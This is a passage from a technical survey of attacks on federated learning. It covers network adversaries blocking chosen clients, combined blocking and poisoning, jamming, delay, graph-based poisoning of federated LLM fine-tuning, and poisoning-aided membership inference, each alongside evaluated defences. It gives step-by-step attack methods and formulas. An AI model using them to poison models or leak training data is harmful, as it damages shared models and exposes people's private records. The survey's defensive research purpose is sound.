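An attacker that starts blocking clients too early will block the wrong ones, but if it waits too long, the model will have already learned the target class. Severi and colleagues estimate how long the attacker should wait using the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set.

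Suppose the server selects $m$ of $n$ clients per round, $k$ clients hold the target class, and the attacker wants to find $k_N$ of them. Once it has seen $i-1$ of the $k$ clients, another one should appear after about $n/(m(k-i+1))$ rounds. Adding up these waits gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k_N}\frac{n}{m(k-i+1)} = \frac{n}{m}\left(H_k - H_{k-k_N}\right),$$

where $H_i = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{i}$ and $H_0 = 0$. With 60 clients, ten per round and 15 that hold the target class, finding all 15 takes $6 \times H_{15}$, or about 20 rounds. The paper gives 16 because it approximates $H_{15}$ by the natural logarithm of 15. Most of this time goes on the last few clients, since the first five take only about two rounds.

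The formula applies to unencrypted traffic, where seeing a client's update once may be enough. For encrypted traffic, the paper analyses a process of elimination. If no client in a round holds the target class, accuracy on that class should not improve, so the attacker can rule out everyone who took part. In the same example, only about 5.6% of rounds have no such client, and the paper estimates that ruling out ten clients takes 26 rounds. That would leave 50 suspects, 30% of whom hold the target class, only slightly more than the 25% among all 60 clients.

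In the experiments, averaging the scores worked much better than this estimate suggests. The tests used handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing images (FashionMNIST) and encyclopaedia articles in 14 categories (DBPedia). In each test, 15 clients had data from the target class. The attacker named 15 clients, and the table shows how many it identified correctly.

| Dataset | Total clients | Random choice | Unencrypted, 30 rounds | Encrypted, 30 rounds | Encrypted, 70 rounds |
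|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 100 | 2.25 | 14.25 | 4.75 | 7 |
| FashionMNIST | 60 | 3.75 | 14.75 | 9 | 11 |
| DBPedia | 60 | 3.75 | 15 | 10 | 11.75 |

Severi and colleagues suggest that identification is easier on the more complex datasets because their classes are more distinct. The model may then forget the target class in rounds without the relevant clients, which makes the error jump. The number of clients probably matters too, because over 30 rounds each client takes part five times on average with 60 clients but only three times with 100.

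The attack depends on repeated participation, which limits it in large services, where the attacker could hardly score a phone that takes part only once. The paper describes its setting as cross-device, but 60 or 100 clients are closer to a large consortium. An attacker who already knows where the relevant people live could skip identifying clients and block that region's traffic.

Hiding who takes part would also make clients harder to identify. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) aims to prevent a network observer from linking traffic to individual participants in federated learning without a central server. However, its threat model covers only passive observers, so it excludes attackers who deliberately drop traffic.

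### What blocking does by itself

In all experiments, the server selected ten clients per round and used plain averaging unless a defence was in place. Only 9 to 15 clients held the target class, which made up 50% or 60% of their data. This concentration helps the attacker because blocking a few clients removes much of what the model could learn about the class.

The table shows final accuracy on class 0 when 15 clients held it and the traffic was encrypted. The attacker watched for 30 rounds before it started blocking.

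| Clients blocked | EMNIST | FashionMNIST | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 | 78% | 38% | 6% |
| 10 | 76% | 13% | 0% |
| 15 | 71% | 1% | 0% |

Blocking five clients at random on DBPedia left accuracy at 54%, so the damage came from choosing the right clients. The weak result on EMNIST is consistent with how poorly the attacker identified the right clients there. When the attacker could read the updates, blocking 15 clients on EMNIST reduced accuracy to 2%.

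On FashionMNIST, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value. The damage depended on how likely those 20 were to include clients with data from the target class.

Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average with encrypted traffic, so an operator who checked only that figure might not notice. The missing updates are easier to spot, because a server that keeps records would see mostly the same clients fail to report every time. Without those records, the losses look like ordinary dropout. If the attacker blocks five of 60 clients, a round of ten loses fewer than one update on average. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend tracking such patterns, and warn that in healthcare the loss of clients from minority populations could leave a model that works poorly for those groups. In a talk also titled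 *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Nita-Rotaru (2023), a co-author of the original paper, lists sustaining the attack over many rounds as one of its main difficulties and notes that information about the whole network is hard to obtain.

### Adding poisoned updates

The compromised clients hold the same kind of data as the honest clients with the target class, but they mislabel the examples of that class. They train on these data and multiply the resulting update by ten, as in model replacement. Blocking the honest clients with the target class should help the poison last, because their correctly labelled data would counteract it.

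Severi and colleagues tested the combination on EMNIST with unencrypted traffic. Fifteen honest clients held examples of the target class, and the server clipped every update to a length of 1. The table gives final accuracy on the target class.

| | No poisoning clients | 7 poisoning clients |
|---|---|---|
| No clients blocked | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 7 clients blocked | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Blocking alone caused a loss of 21 percentage points and poisoning alone a loss of 14. Together they caused a loss of 40, slightly more than the sum of 35. The results are averages of only four runs, so the extra five points are weak evidence that the attacks strengthen each other. But their effects clearly add up, while many combinations of poisoning attacks do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

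The combined attack also requires blocking seven clients and controlling seven others, so comparing it with seven of either kind alone favours the combination. A fairer test would also include blocking 14 clients alone and poisoning through 14 alone. In the unencrypted tests without clipping, blocking ten clients reduced accuracy to 0.50 and blocking all 15 reduced it to 0.02, so blocking 14 might have done at least as much harm as the combination. Combining the two makes most sense for an attacker who has reached the limit of one method but can still use the other.

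Clipping also affects whether combining the attacks is worthwhile. Without clipping, poisoning alone did more harm than blocking, even when the attacker knew from the start which clients held the target class. A few scaled updates were enough to ruin accuracy on that class, so blocking could do little further damage. Blocking becomes more valuable with clipping, because clipping weakens the scaled updates but cannot restore the blocked clients' updates.

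When training lasted 50 rounds instead of 100, blocking appeared more effective than poisoning, at least with clipping in place. A model that has barely begun to learn a class needs examples of it, and blocking delays them. The difference between the two attacks shrinks later in training.

### Selecting the useful clients more often

The paper's defence, *UpSampling*, adapts the attacker's method. The server uses its own examples of the target class to score the clients, then selects the highest-scoring ones more often. It can usually see each client's update, so it can score clients individually even when encryption prevents the attacker from doing so.

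If the server favours $k_S$ of $n$ clients by a factor $\lambda$, the probability of drawing each client becomes

$$p_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda}{n} & \text{for a favoured client} \\[2ex] \dfrac{n-k_S\lambda}{n(n-k_S)} & \text{for any other client.} \end{cases}$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 2$. With 60 clients and 15 favoured ones, each favoured client's selection probability rises from 1/60 to 1/30, and every other client's falls to 1/90. Favoured clients then account for half of the selections on average instead of a quarter.

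UpSampling helps only if some useful clients can still reach the server. It makes their updates more frequent to compensate for the blocked ones. It does not limit the length of a poisoned update, so the server also needs clipping. The table shows final accuracy on the target class under blocking and poisoning, with unencrypted traffic.

| Target class | Clients that hold it | No attack | No defence | Clipping | UpSampling | Both |
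|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, class 1 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| EMNIST, class 1 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| EMNIST, class 0 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| EMNIST, class 1 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

On DBPedia, neither defence made any real difference alone, but together they raised accuracy to 0.94, above its original level. This is good evidence that a combined attack can require a combined defence. The attack may still have been doing harm, though, because UpSampling can improve accuracy on a rare class even without an attack. The right baseline would be a model trained with UpSampling and no attacker, but the paper does not report one.

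The recovery on EMNIST was much weaker, but the attack was also larger. When 15 clients held the target class, the attacker blocked ten clients and used ten to poison the model, each two thirds of the number holding the class. On DBPedia the proportion was one third, or five of each. The results therefore do not show whether EMNIST is harder to defend or whether the larger attack caused the weaker recovery.

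Encryption helped the defence considerably, because the attacker chose clients less accurately while the server could still read every update. Under secure aggregation, the server has to identify useful clients from the combined update, as the attacker does. The next table gives accuracy with both defences in place.

| Target class | Clients that hold it | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Secure aggregation |
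|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, class 1 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| EMNIST, class 1 | 15 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| EMNIST, class 0 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| EMNIST, class 1 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Secure aggregation weakened the defence by up to 15 points in these examples, but on EMNIST the results were still better than with unencrypted traffic. The results assume that clipping still works, which under secure aggregation would require clients to prove the length of their updates.

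UpSampling has other limits. The operator must know which class to protect and have examples of it. Favouring clients for one class leaves fewer selections for the rest, which could become a problem if the server tried to protect many classes at once. If the attacker blocks every client with the target class, the server has no clients to favour, although Severi and colleagues suggest that it could recruit new ones with the missing data. A compromised client could also send helpful updates until the server favours it and only then start poisoning, but the experiments do not test this.

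### When blocking creates a hostile majority

Severi and colleagues tested plain averaging and clipping. Blocking honest clients can damage rules such as the median in a different way, because these rules need most of the updates that arrive to come from honest clients.

Suppose six honest clients send an update of 1 and four hostile clients send −1. The median is 1. If the attacker blocks three of the honest clients, three updates of 1 and four of −1 remain, and the median becomes −1. The attacker has reversed the result without changing any update or adding any client. Adding three hostile clients instead would have had the same effect. So would taking over just two honest clients, because each takeover removes an honest update and adds a hostile one.

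Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give a formula for this shift. If $f$ of $N$ clients are hostile, and hostile and honest clients take part with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_H$, the expected hostile share among participants is approximately

$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B + (N-f)\,p_H}.$$

If every hostile update arrives, an attacker with 40% of the clients must block a third of the honest updates for its own to make up half of those received. An attacker with 20% must block three quarters, and one with 1% must block about 99%. Creating a majority by blocking is therefore realistic mainly for an attacker who already controls a large minority, or in a small federation where blocking a few clients makes a big difference.

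Some rules lose their guarantee before hostile clients make up half of the round. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of hostile ones. A round of ten updates with three hostile ones meets this condition, but if the attacker blocks two honest clients, only eight updates remain and the condition no longer holds. The attack may still fail, but the proof no longer rules out its success.

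Random selection can produce hostile majorities even when nobody blocks anything. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server should select to avoid this. Let $b$ of $n$ clients be hostile, let $\hat{n}$ be the number selected per round, and let $\hat{b}$ be the number of hostile updates that the merging rule can tolerate. The hostile clients stay within that limit in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$ if

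$$\hat{n} \ge \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\ln\!\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat{b}/\hat{n},\, b/n)}\right\},$$

where $D(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how far apart two proportions are. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, a rule that tolerates any hostile minority needs about 25 clients per round when 10% of all clients are hostile, and about 130 when 30% are.

The calculation assumes that the server receives an update from every client it selects. An attacker who blocks honest clients breaks this assumption, so the calculated sample size may be too small. Operators who expect blocking would have to allow for it when they choose the sample size.

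Clipping does not solve the problem either. *Power to the Clients* (2025) studies "dictator" clients, which try to erase everyone else's contribution to the model. Clipping stopped a single dictator, but when dictators were the majority, their clipped updates still outweighed the honest ones.

### Defences against a shifted majority

Maric and Abbas propose that the server skip any round with too few updates, or store updates until it has enough. They tested both ideas in small simulations with 200 clients, 15% of them hostile. When each client had a 2% chance of taking part, about four did so per round, and hostile clients supplied at least a third of the updates in over 21% of rounds. At 3% participation, the median ended with an error at least ten times as large as at 30%. Skipping rounds with fewer than eight updates prevented the sudden errors but slowed training, while storing updates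 until eight had arrived preserved most of the speed.

Smaller rounds also make the average of the honest updates noisier, so hostile clients may not explain the whole difference in error. More importantly, requiring a minimum number of updates protects against bad luck better than against deliberate blocking. If the attacker lets through three honest updates for every four hostile ones, waiting for more updates leaves the hostile share at 57%.

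A server can instead limit what a hostile majority can do. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) presents Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, a method that clips the change in each client's gradient (the direction and size of the model adjustment computed from its data) instead of the gradient itself. The method is meant to stay reliable even if hostile clients form a majority in some rounds. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada argue in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) that it is inefficient for deep learning because it needs large batches of data or a pass over all of a client's data. In their tests, a version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP adapted to deep learning was stable in many settings but less accurate than their own method, and it sometimes failed badly on non-IID data.

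Their method, *DeMoA*, keeps a record of every client's contribution and includes absent clients when it merges. The record is a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less, known as *momentum*. If client $i$ takes part with probability $p$, the server uses

$$m_i^t = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,g_i^t & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part} \\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

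where $g_i^t$ is the client's new gradient and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The merging rule then receives an entry for every client, so hostile clients remain a minority as long as they are a minority overall.

Otsuka and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, five of them hostile. When each client had a 10% chance of taking part, standard methods with robust aggregation collapsed during the first pass through CIFAR-10. DeMoA kept training and had the best final accuracy in most settings, but did poorly with some merging rules.

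These tests used random selection, but an attacker who blocks the same clients for a long time is harder to defend against. In the example with ten clients, the server would at first still count the three blocked clients' last contributions of 1, and the median would stay at 1. But DeMoA shrinks the entries of absent clients in every round. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, an entry falls to 36% of its value after 20 rounds and to less than 1% after 100. The median would fall towards 0 with it, so the attacker could stall training, though this is still considerably better than a median of −1, which would reverse it.

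Like FoolsGold, DeMoA relies on inspecting and storing each client's contributions, so it is unsuitable for secure aggregation or for services where most phones take part only once.

### When the server's host does the blocking

An attacker who controls the machine that runs the server can block clients without controlling the network. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines servers that merge updates inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor. The attacker cannot read the updates or change the merging program, but can withhold messages and can also restore an earlier saved state to run a round again.

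Rerunning a round gives the host a better way to identify useful clients than the method Severi and colleagues describe. The host can merge the same updates with and without those from a group of clients and compare the resulting models, whereas a network attacker has to infer each client's contribution from rounds that differ in many other ways. In one example with 100 clients, the host excluded 25 that had images of trucks, and the resulting model was poor at recognising trucks.

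*DIST-FL* uses several servers that check one another. To tolerate up to $f$ hostile servers, the system needs $2f + 1$ servers in total, and the one leading a round cannot merge updates until $f + 1$ servers have confirmed which ones they received. With five servers, up to two of them hostile, at least one of the three confirmations must come from an honest server, and the leader has to include any update that this server reports. A shared record that nobody can rewrite prevents the host from rerunning rounds. Wu and colleagues ran a prototype on 50 cloud machines in three data centres with up to 3,400 clients.

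The design assumes that honest clients can reach the servers within a limited time, so it does not help a client whose connection the attacker blocks. It also relies on whatever robust aggregation rule the operator runs inside the protected environment to handle poisoned updates. Protecting the list of updates could make that rule more reliable, since a hostile host could no longer remove honest updates to give poisoned ones a majority. However, Wu and colleagues did not test blocking and poisoning together.

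## Eavesdropping, jamming, delay and network position as aids to poisoning

An attacker with network access can aid poisoning in ways other than blocking chosen clients. The attacker can eavesdrop on updates to learn what a malicious one must look like to avoid detection. Jamming cuts clients off by radio interference, and delay makes honest updates out of date. Where clients exchange models directly, an attacker in a well-connected position can spread a backdoor further. Researchers have tested poisoning under all four conditions, but the delays were random, not caused by the attacker.

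### Imitating overheard updates

A Little Is Enough and similar attacks need the mean and spread of the honest updates. The nine scattered honest updates used earlier (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. An attacker who overhears all of them and wants to lower the mean can send a value 1.5 standard deviations below it, or −1.7, which is within the honest range. An attacker who knows only what two compromised clients would honestly have sent, 2 and 3, gets 1.75 from the same calculation. That is above the true mean, so sending it would raise the mean instead of lowering it.

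*Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that extracts more from overheard updates than their mean and spread. The attack uses a *graph autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress a graph and reconstruct it. The attacker needs no training data but must read other clients' updates. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (2024) presents a later version and states that the attacker's access depends on their ability to eavesdrop.

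Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the idea to clients that jointly adapt a language model to sort texts by topic. The attacker selects 500 or 1,000 parameters and makes each one a node in a graph. Two nodes have a strong link if their parameters vary in similar ways across the overheard updates. The autoencoder learns these links, and the attacker uses the reconstructed graph to generate a new update with similar relationships between parameters. The attacker then adjusts this update, $u_a$, to solve

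$$\max_{u_a} F(w') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u_a - g \rVert \le d_{\max}, \quad \cos(u_a, u_i) \le s_{\max},$$

where $F(w')$ is the error of the resulting global model, $g$ is the merged update and $u_i$ is an honest update. The second limit is there because a server may suspect updates that are too much alike.

With five honest clients and two hostile ones, the attack reduced two models' accuracy on Yahoo! Answers questions, from 64% to 49% for Pythia and from 68% to 54% for Qwen2.5. The hostile updates were about as far from the merged update as the honest ones. A Little Is Enough did less damage and was easier to spot, because its updates were unusually close to the average.

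These results do not show how much the eavesdropping contributed, because every attack Cai and colleagues compared used information from honest updates. The attack did less damage when they replaced the graph method with a simple average, but that average was also taken from overheard updates. PoisonedFL, the fake-client attack described earlier, did serious damage without using overheard updates. Cai and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the server's limits, and they measure distance and similarity but do not test the attack against Krum or another robust rule.

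### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption would prevent an outsider from reading the updates, and authentication would let the receiver detect and reject any that the outsider had forged or altered. Neither helps against a compromised client, which has valid keys and can send a poisoned update over a secure connection.

Encryption also offers less protection in *peer-to-peer* training, which has no central server. Each client, or peer, sends its model to its neighbours, so an attacker who controls one peer can read its neighbours' updates without breaking any encryption. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker with this access in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*.

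An outsider can learn about the model a client is training even when the client's traffic is encrypted. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tested this on a small 5G network with three clients. The base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that show which device may transmit and how much data it may send. From five minutes of these messages, the researchers could tell which of three families of neural network a client was training, with an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect). They also matched the devices' changing identifiers to the right devices without error.

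The method was much less reliable on unfamiliar traffic, 89% of which it wrongly assigned to one of the three families. Shuvo and colleagues did not combine it with poisoning. For an attacker who also poisons the model, knowing who takes part may be more useful than knowing the type of network, because the blocking attack in the previous section depends on identifying participants. Dummy traffic could hide the pattern but would use extra bandwidth.

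### Jamming and poisoning together

*Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022) distinguishes between jamming the uplink, which makes the server miss a client's update, and jamming the downlink, which makes a client miss the new global model. The paper's attacker can jam only a limited number of clients, so it has to choose the ones that matter most.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of jamming and data poisoning together. In the simulation, 100 vehicles trained a model, peer to peer, to recognise malicious messages. The attacker poisoned the vehicles that had been most accurate when training alone by flipping labels in their data, and jammed those that had been most accurate when training together, cutting them off from their neighbours. The table shows average accuracy when the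 attacker flipped every label on the poisoned vehicles.

| Vehicles jammed | 25 poisoned | 47 poisoned | 70 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| 25 | 72.3% | 48.4% | 52.8% |
| 47 | 70.4% | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| 70 | 66.5% | 47.3% | 52.6% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 80.0%. Poisoning 47 vehicles alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and jamming 20 to 30 alone lowered it by only 2 to 3. Poisoning 47 and jamming 25 together lowered it by 32 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses. But this large effect appears only in the middle column, and with 70 vehicles poisoned, jamming 47 raised accuracy.

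A second set of tests suggests why jamming can backfire. The attacker chose vehicles by how well connected they were, and apparently jammed and poisoned the same ones. Adding jamming made the attack slightly stronger than poisoning alone in eight of nine settings when half the labels were flipped, but slightly weaker in eight of nine when all were flipped. Demir and colleagues explain that a jammed vehicle can no longer pass on a misleading model. An attacker would therefore do better to jam honest vehicles and leave the poisoned ones connected.

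The study did not test any defences or compare attacks with equal resources. An attacker would also struggle to find out in advance which vehicles were most accurate.

Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor attack combined with lost updates in a network of 60 peers, three of them hostile. Each peer missed updates from up to six neighbours. The lost updates helped the attacker while the model's accuracy was 80% to 90%, but not once it had reached 95%. These failures occurred at random in the experiment, although the paper's introduction describes the attacker as causing them. Deliberately cutting off the honest peers that best counteract the backdoor might help the attacker more.

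Surveys describe other possible combinations without measuring them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that in systems that record training on a blockchain, jamming honest participants could help hostile ones gain control of the record.

Redundant paths can reduce the damage from jamming. In Syros and colleagues' system, clients can send updates through other peers, so an update can still arrive if one link fails. This does not help if interference disrupts the client's only radio connection, and the extra paths also carry poisoned updates. Monitoring which clients drop out can expose jamming as well as blocking, but it cannot restore the lost updates. It is also harder among vehicles, which lose and regain connections as they move.

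### Delay when the server does not wait

If the server waits for every selected client, a delayed update holds up the whole round. *Asynchronous* training avoids this by applying each update as soon as it arrives. If client $i$ trained on a model that is $\tau_i$ rounds old, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,u_i^{t-\tau_i}.$$

Suppose the best value for a parameter is 10, and each client's update closes half the gap between its copy of the model and 10. A client that starts from 0 sends +5. If the global model has reached 9 by the time this update arrives, a fresh update would be +0.5, but applying the old one with $\eta = 1$ moves the model to 14. The delay makes the update harmful even though the client is honest and nobody has altered what it sent.

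Delay also makes poisoned updates harder to recognise. The median and Krum compare many updates trained from the same global model, but an asynchronous server receives updates one at a time, trained from different versions of the model. An honest update trained from an old version may therefore look as abnormal as a poisoned one.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, propose a defence that compares each client with its own past. If the client's last update was $u_i'$, trained on the model $w'$, and it now sends $u_i$, trained on $w$, the server calculates

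$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert u_i - u_i' \rVert}{\lVert w - w' \rVert}.$$

A high $\lambda_i$ means that the update has changed a lot although the model has not. The server rejects updates whose $\lambda_i$ is above the 80th percentile of past values. It then uses every other client's earlier updates to estimate what that client would have sent, and takes the median of these estimates and the new update.

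The researchers tested ten attacks with 20% of clients hostile and updates up to ten rounds old. On CIFAR-10, a scaled backdoor succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 3% of the time with SecureAFL. On clothing images, they also varied the maximum delay from 5 to 50 rounds. Under one attack with long delays, the model's accuracy was close to random guessing with an older defence, Kardam, but remained stable with SecureAFL. SecureAFL's estimates are rough, with an average error of 59% of the length of the real update even late in training on the clothing images. Like FoolsGold, SecureAFL requires the server to see each client's updates.

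In these tests, random delays affected hostile and honest clients alike. A network-level attacker would delay only the honest updates, which should be harder to defend against. The paper's theory also suggests that long delays are risky, because one term in its bound on the model's error grows with the square of the maximum delay.

The server can limit staleness by rejecting updates above a certain age. But if the attacker delays honest updates beyond the limit, the server discards them, which has the same effect as blocking them. A strict limit also excludes honest clients with slow devices. The server can also reduce staleness by changing how often it gives work to each client, but this can slow training. In one test in *Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025), the setting with the least staleness took seven to eight times as long to complete 3,000 updates.

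### A well-connected position among peers

In federated learning with a central server, every client sends its update directly to the server that builds the global model. In peer-to-peer training, a poisoned model has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, and honest peers dilute it at every step. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, ask which peers an attacker should choose if they can compromise only a fixed number.

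In their system, each peer averages its own model with its neighbours' models. Let $W$ be the table of weights used in the averaging, so that $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight with which peer $k$'s model reaches peer $i$ after $t$ exchanges. For a set $B$ of hostile peers and a set $H$ of honest ones, the average exposure over $T$ rounds is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

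Suppose six peers, two of them hostile, form a ring, and each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour. If the hostile peers are side by side, only two of the four honest peers have a hostile neighbour, and the average exposure in the first round is 1/6. If the hostile peers are opposite each other, all four honest peers have a hostile neighbour, and the average exposure is 1/3.

To find a good placement, the attacker adds one peer at a time, choosing the one that raises exposure most, and then tries swapping peers until no swap helps. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this with 50 peers, five of them hostile, over 30 rounds of digit recognition. The hostile peers used BadNets, the simple backdoor that relies on poisoned data alone. The table shows the average attack success rate among honest peers in four of the six types of network.

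| Network | Random placement | Peers with most neighbours | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tightly linked groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Peers linked to those nearby | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |

Position mattered most in networks where some peers were much better connected than others. Choosing the peers with the most neighbours worked well in those networks but not in the first two, where these peers may reach mostly the same part of the network.

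The attackers' positions in the network also affected how secure a defence appeared. In the BALANCE defence, each peer accepts only models close to its own. With four hostile peers out of 20, placed as in BALANCE's original evaluation, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the same number of attackers to high-exposure positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. The attacker in these tests knew the whole network, which did not change during training. Real attackers may also be limited to the peers they can compromise.

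Syros and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only 20% of the network eventually reached 98% attack success, compared with 99% for one who saw all of it. Well-connected positions were about twice as effective as random ones while the model's accuracy was in the low 90s, but every placement worked once accuracy reached 97%. The attackers multiplied their updates by ten, which probably helped the backdoor spread from less connected positions. Position may therefore matter most when training is short or the attacker does not scale the updates.

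Their defence clips neighbours' updates to a limit of 0.1 and a peer's own updates to a limit of 1. A single limit of 0.25 for both reduced attack success only to 40% and made the model much less accurate. With separate limits, attack success fell to zero and accuracy was 96% after 200 rounds, even with 10% of peers hostile. The defence slows training when peers hold different kinds of data, because each peer learns less from its neighbours. Syros and colleagues tested it against attackers in well-connected positions, but not against the high-exposure placements that defeated BALANCE.

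## Poisoning combined with attacks on privacy

An attacker can also poison a model to learn about other clients' data. In *membership inference*, which FedGuard adapts as a defence, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If several hospitals train a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish attacks that only observe the model from those that inject crafted examples and watch how the model's error changes.

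An attacker who only observes the model relies on it being more accurate and confident on records it was trained on than on new ones. The difference is often small because a good model also classifies most new records correctly.

Poisoning can widen the gap between the model's confidence on records that honest clients hold and its confidence on records that nobody holds. The attacker trains on a record with a wrong label, which pushes the global model towards an error. If an honest client holds the same record with the correct label, its training pushes the model back. If nobody holds the record, the error remains. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% for a record that an honest client holds and 85% for one that nobody holds. The attacker lowers both by 20 points per round, and the honest client restores 15 points for its own record. After three rounds the probabilities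 are 75% and 25%, and the attacker can easily tell the two records apart. The honest clients' corrections, which hinder backdoor attacks, here reveal which records those clients hold.

The attacker needs a candidate record to test. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious attack that aims to reconstruct the training examples.

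### Making an honest client the scapegoat

An update trained on wrong labels usually points away from honest ones, so robust aggregation may remove it. AgrEvader, an attack from 2023, mixes the harmful update with one from ordinary examples to keep the result close to honest updates in distance. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, use a similar mixture but control its angle. Their attack, FedPoisonMIA, has four steps:

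1. The attacker gives each record they want to test a random wrong label and computes an update $u_{\text{attack}}$ from these records. The main tests used 300.
2. From another 300 records with correct labels, the attacker picks 30 to produce a masking update, $u_{\text{mask}}$. The attacker adds them one at a time, always choosing the record that moves the mixture furthest from some honest update without exceeding the limit below.
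3. The attacker keeps these 30 records and adjusts the weight $\alpha$ of the harmful part in the same way.
4. The attacker sends the mixture to the server and later checks which of the tested records the global model classifies correctly. Those are the likely members.

The mixture and its limit are

$$u_a = \alpha\,u_{\text{attack}} + u_{\text{mask}}, \qquad \max_i \angle(u_a, u_i) \le \max_{i,j} \angle(u_i, u_j),$$

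where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are honest updates. The hostile update may be as far from an honest one as the two most different honest updates are from each other, but no further.

Suppose three honest updates point in the directions 0°, 20° and 50°, and the server discards the update with the largest average angle to the others. If an attacker submits an update at 120°, its average angle is 97° and the server discards it. If the attacker submits one at 50° instead, it satisfies the limit and its average angle is 27°. The honest update at 0° then has the largest average, 40°, so the server discards that update.

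On hospital data, the attack correctly classified 81% to 95% of records as members or non-members when the attacker chose the masking records as described, compared with 74% to 77% when the masking records were random.

### How much the attack revealed

Mo and colleagues used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, STL10 and FER2013, which contains facial expressions) and Texas100, which contains 67,330 hospital discharge records. By default, one of the ten clients was hostile, and 80% of the clients took part in each round. The table shows attack accuracy on Texas100 with IID data. The passive attacker only observes the model, while the gradient ascent attacker raises the model's error on the tested records without disguising the attack.

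| Merging rule | Passive | Gradient ascent | AgrEvader | FedPoisonMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 64.3% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| Median | 58.3% | 82.0% | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.0% | 81.0% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.6% | 86.3% | 83.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSight | 73.0% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Rejection by error and loss | 64.3% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| ATM (the paper's defence) | 60.0% | 76.6% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

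Poisoning clearly increased the leak under every aggregation rule. Robust aggregation did little to prevent this, and FedPoisonMIA was even slightly more accurate under the median than under plain averaging. The median worked much better on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the attack's accuracy from 91.3% to 75.3%.

AgrEvader did worse than undisguised gradient ascent under six of the seven rules. With non-IID data it did better under four of them, so its disguise seems to help only in some conditions.

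The attacker's share of the clients strongly affected the attack's accuracy. With three hostile clients out of ten on Texas100, FedPoisonMIA came close to 100% accuracy under plain averaging, the trimmed mean and a rule that keeps only the largest entries of each update, while the earlier attacks reached about 90%. When Mo and colleagues kept one hostile client and increased the total number of clients from 8 to 30, the attack's accuracy fell because the hostile update made up less of the average. The results therefore apply mainly to small consortia.

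The figures are also somewhat optimistic for the attacker. They come from the best round of each attack, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the right answers. In the default setting, the attacker also sees every honest update.

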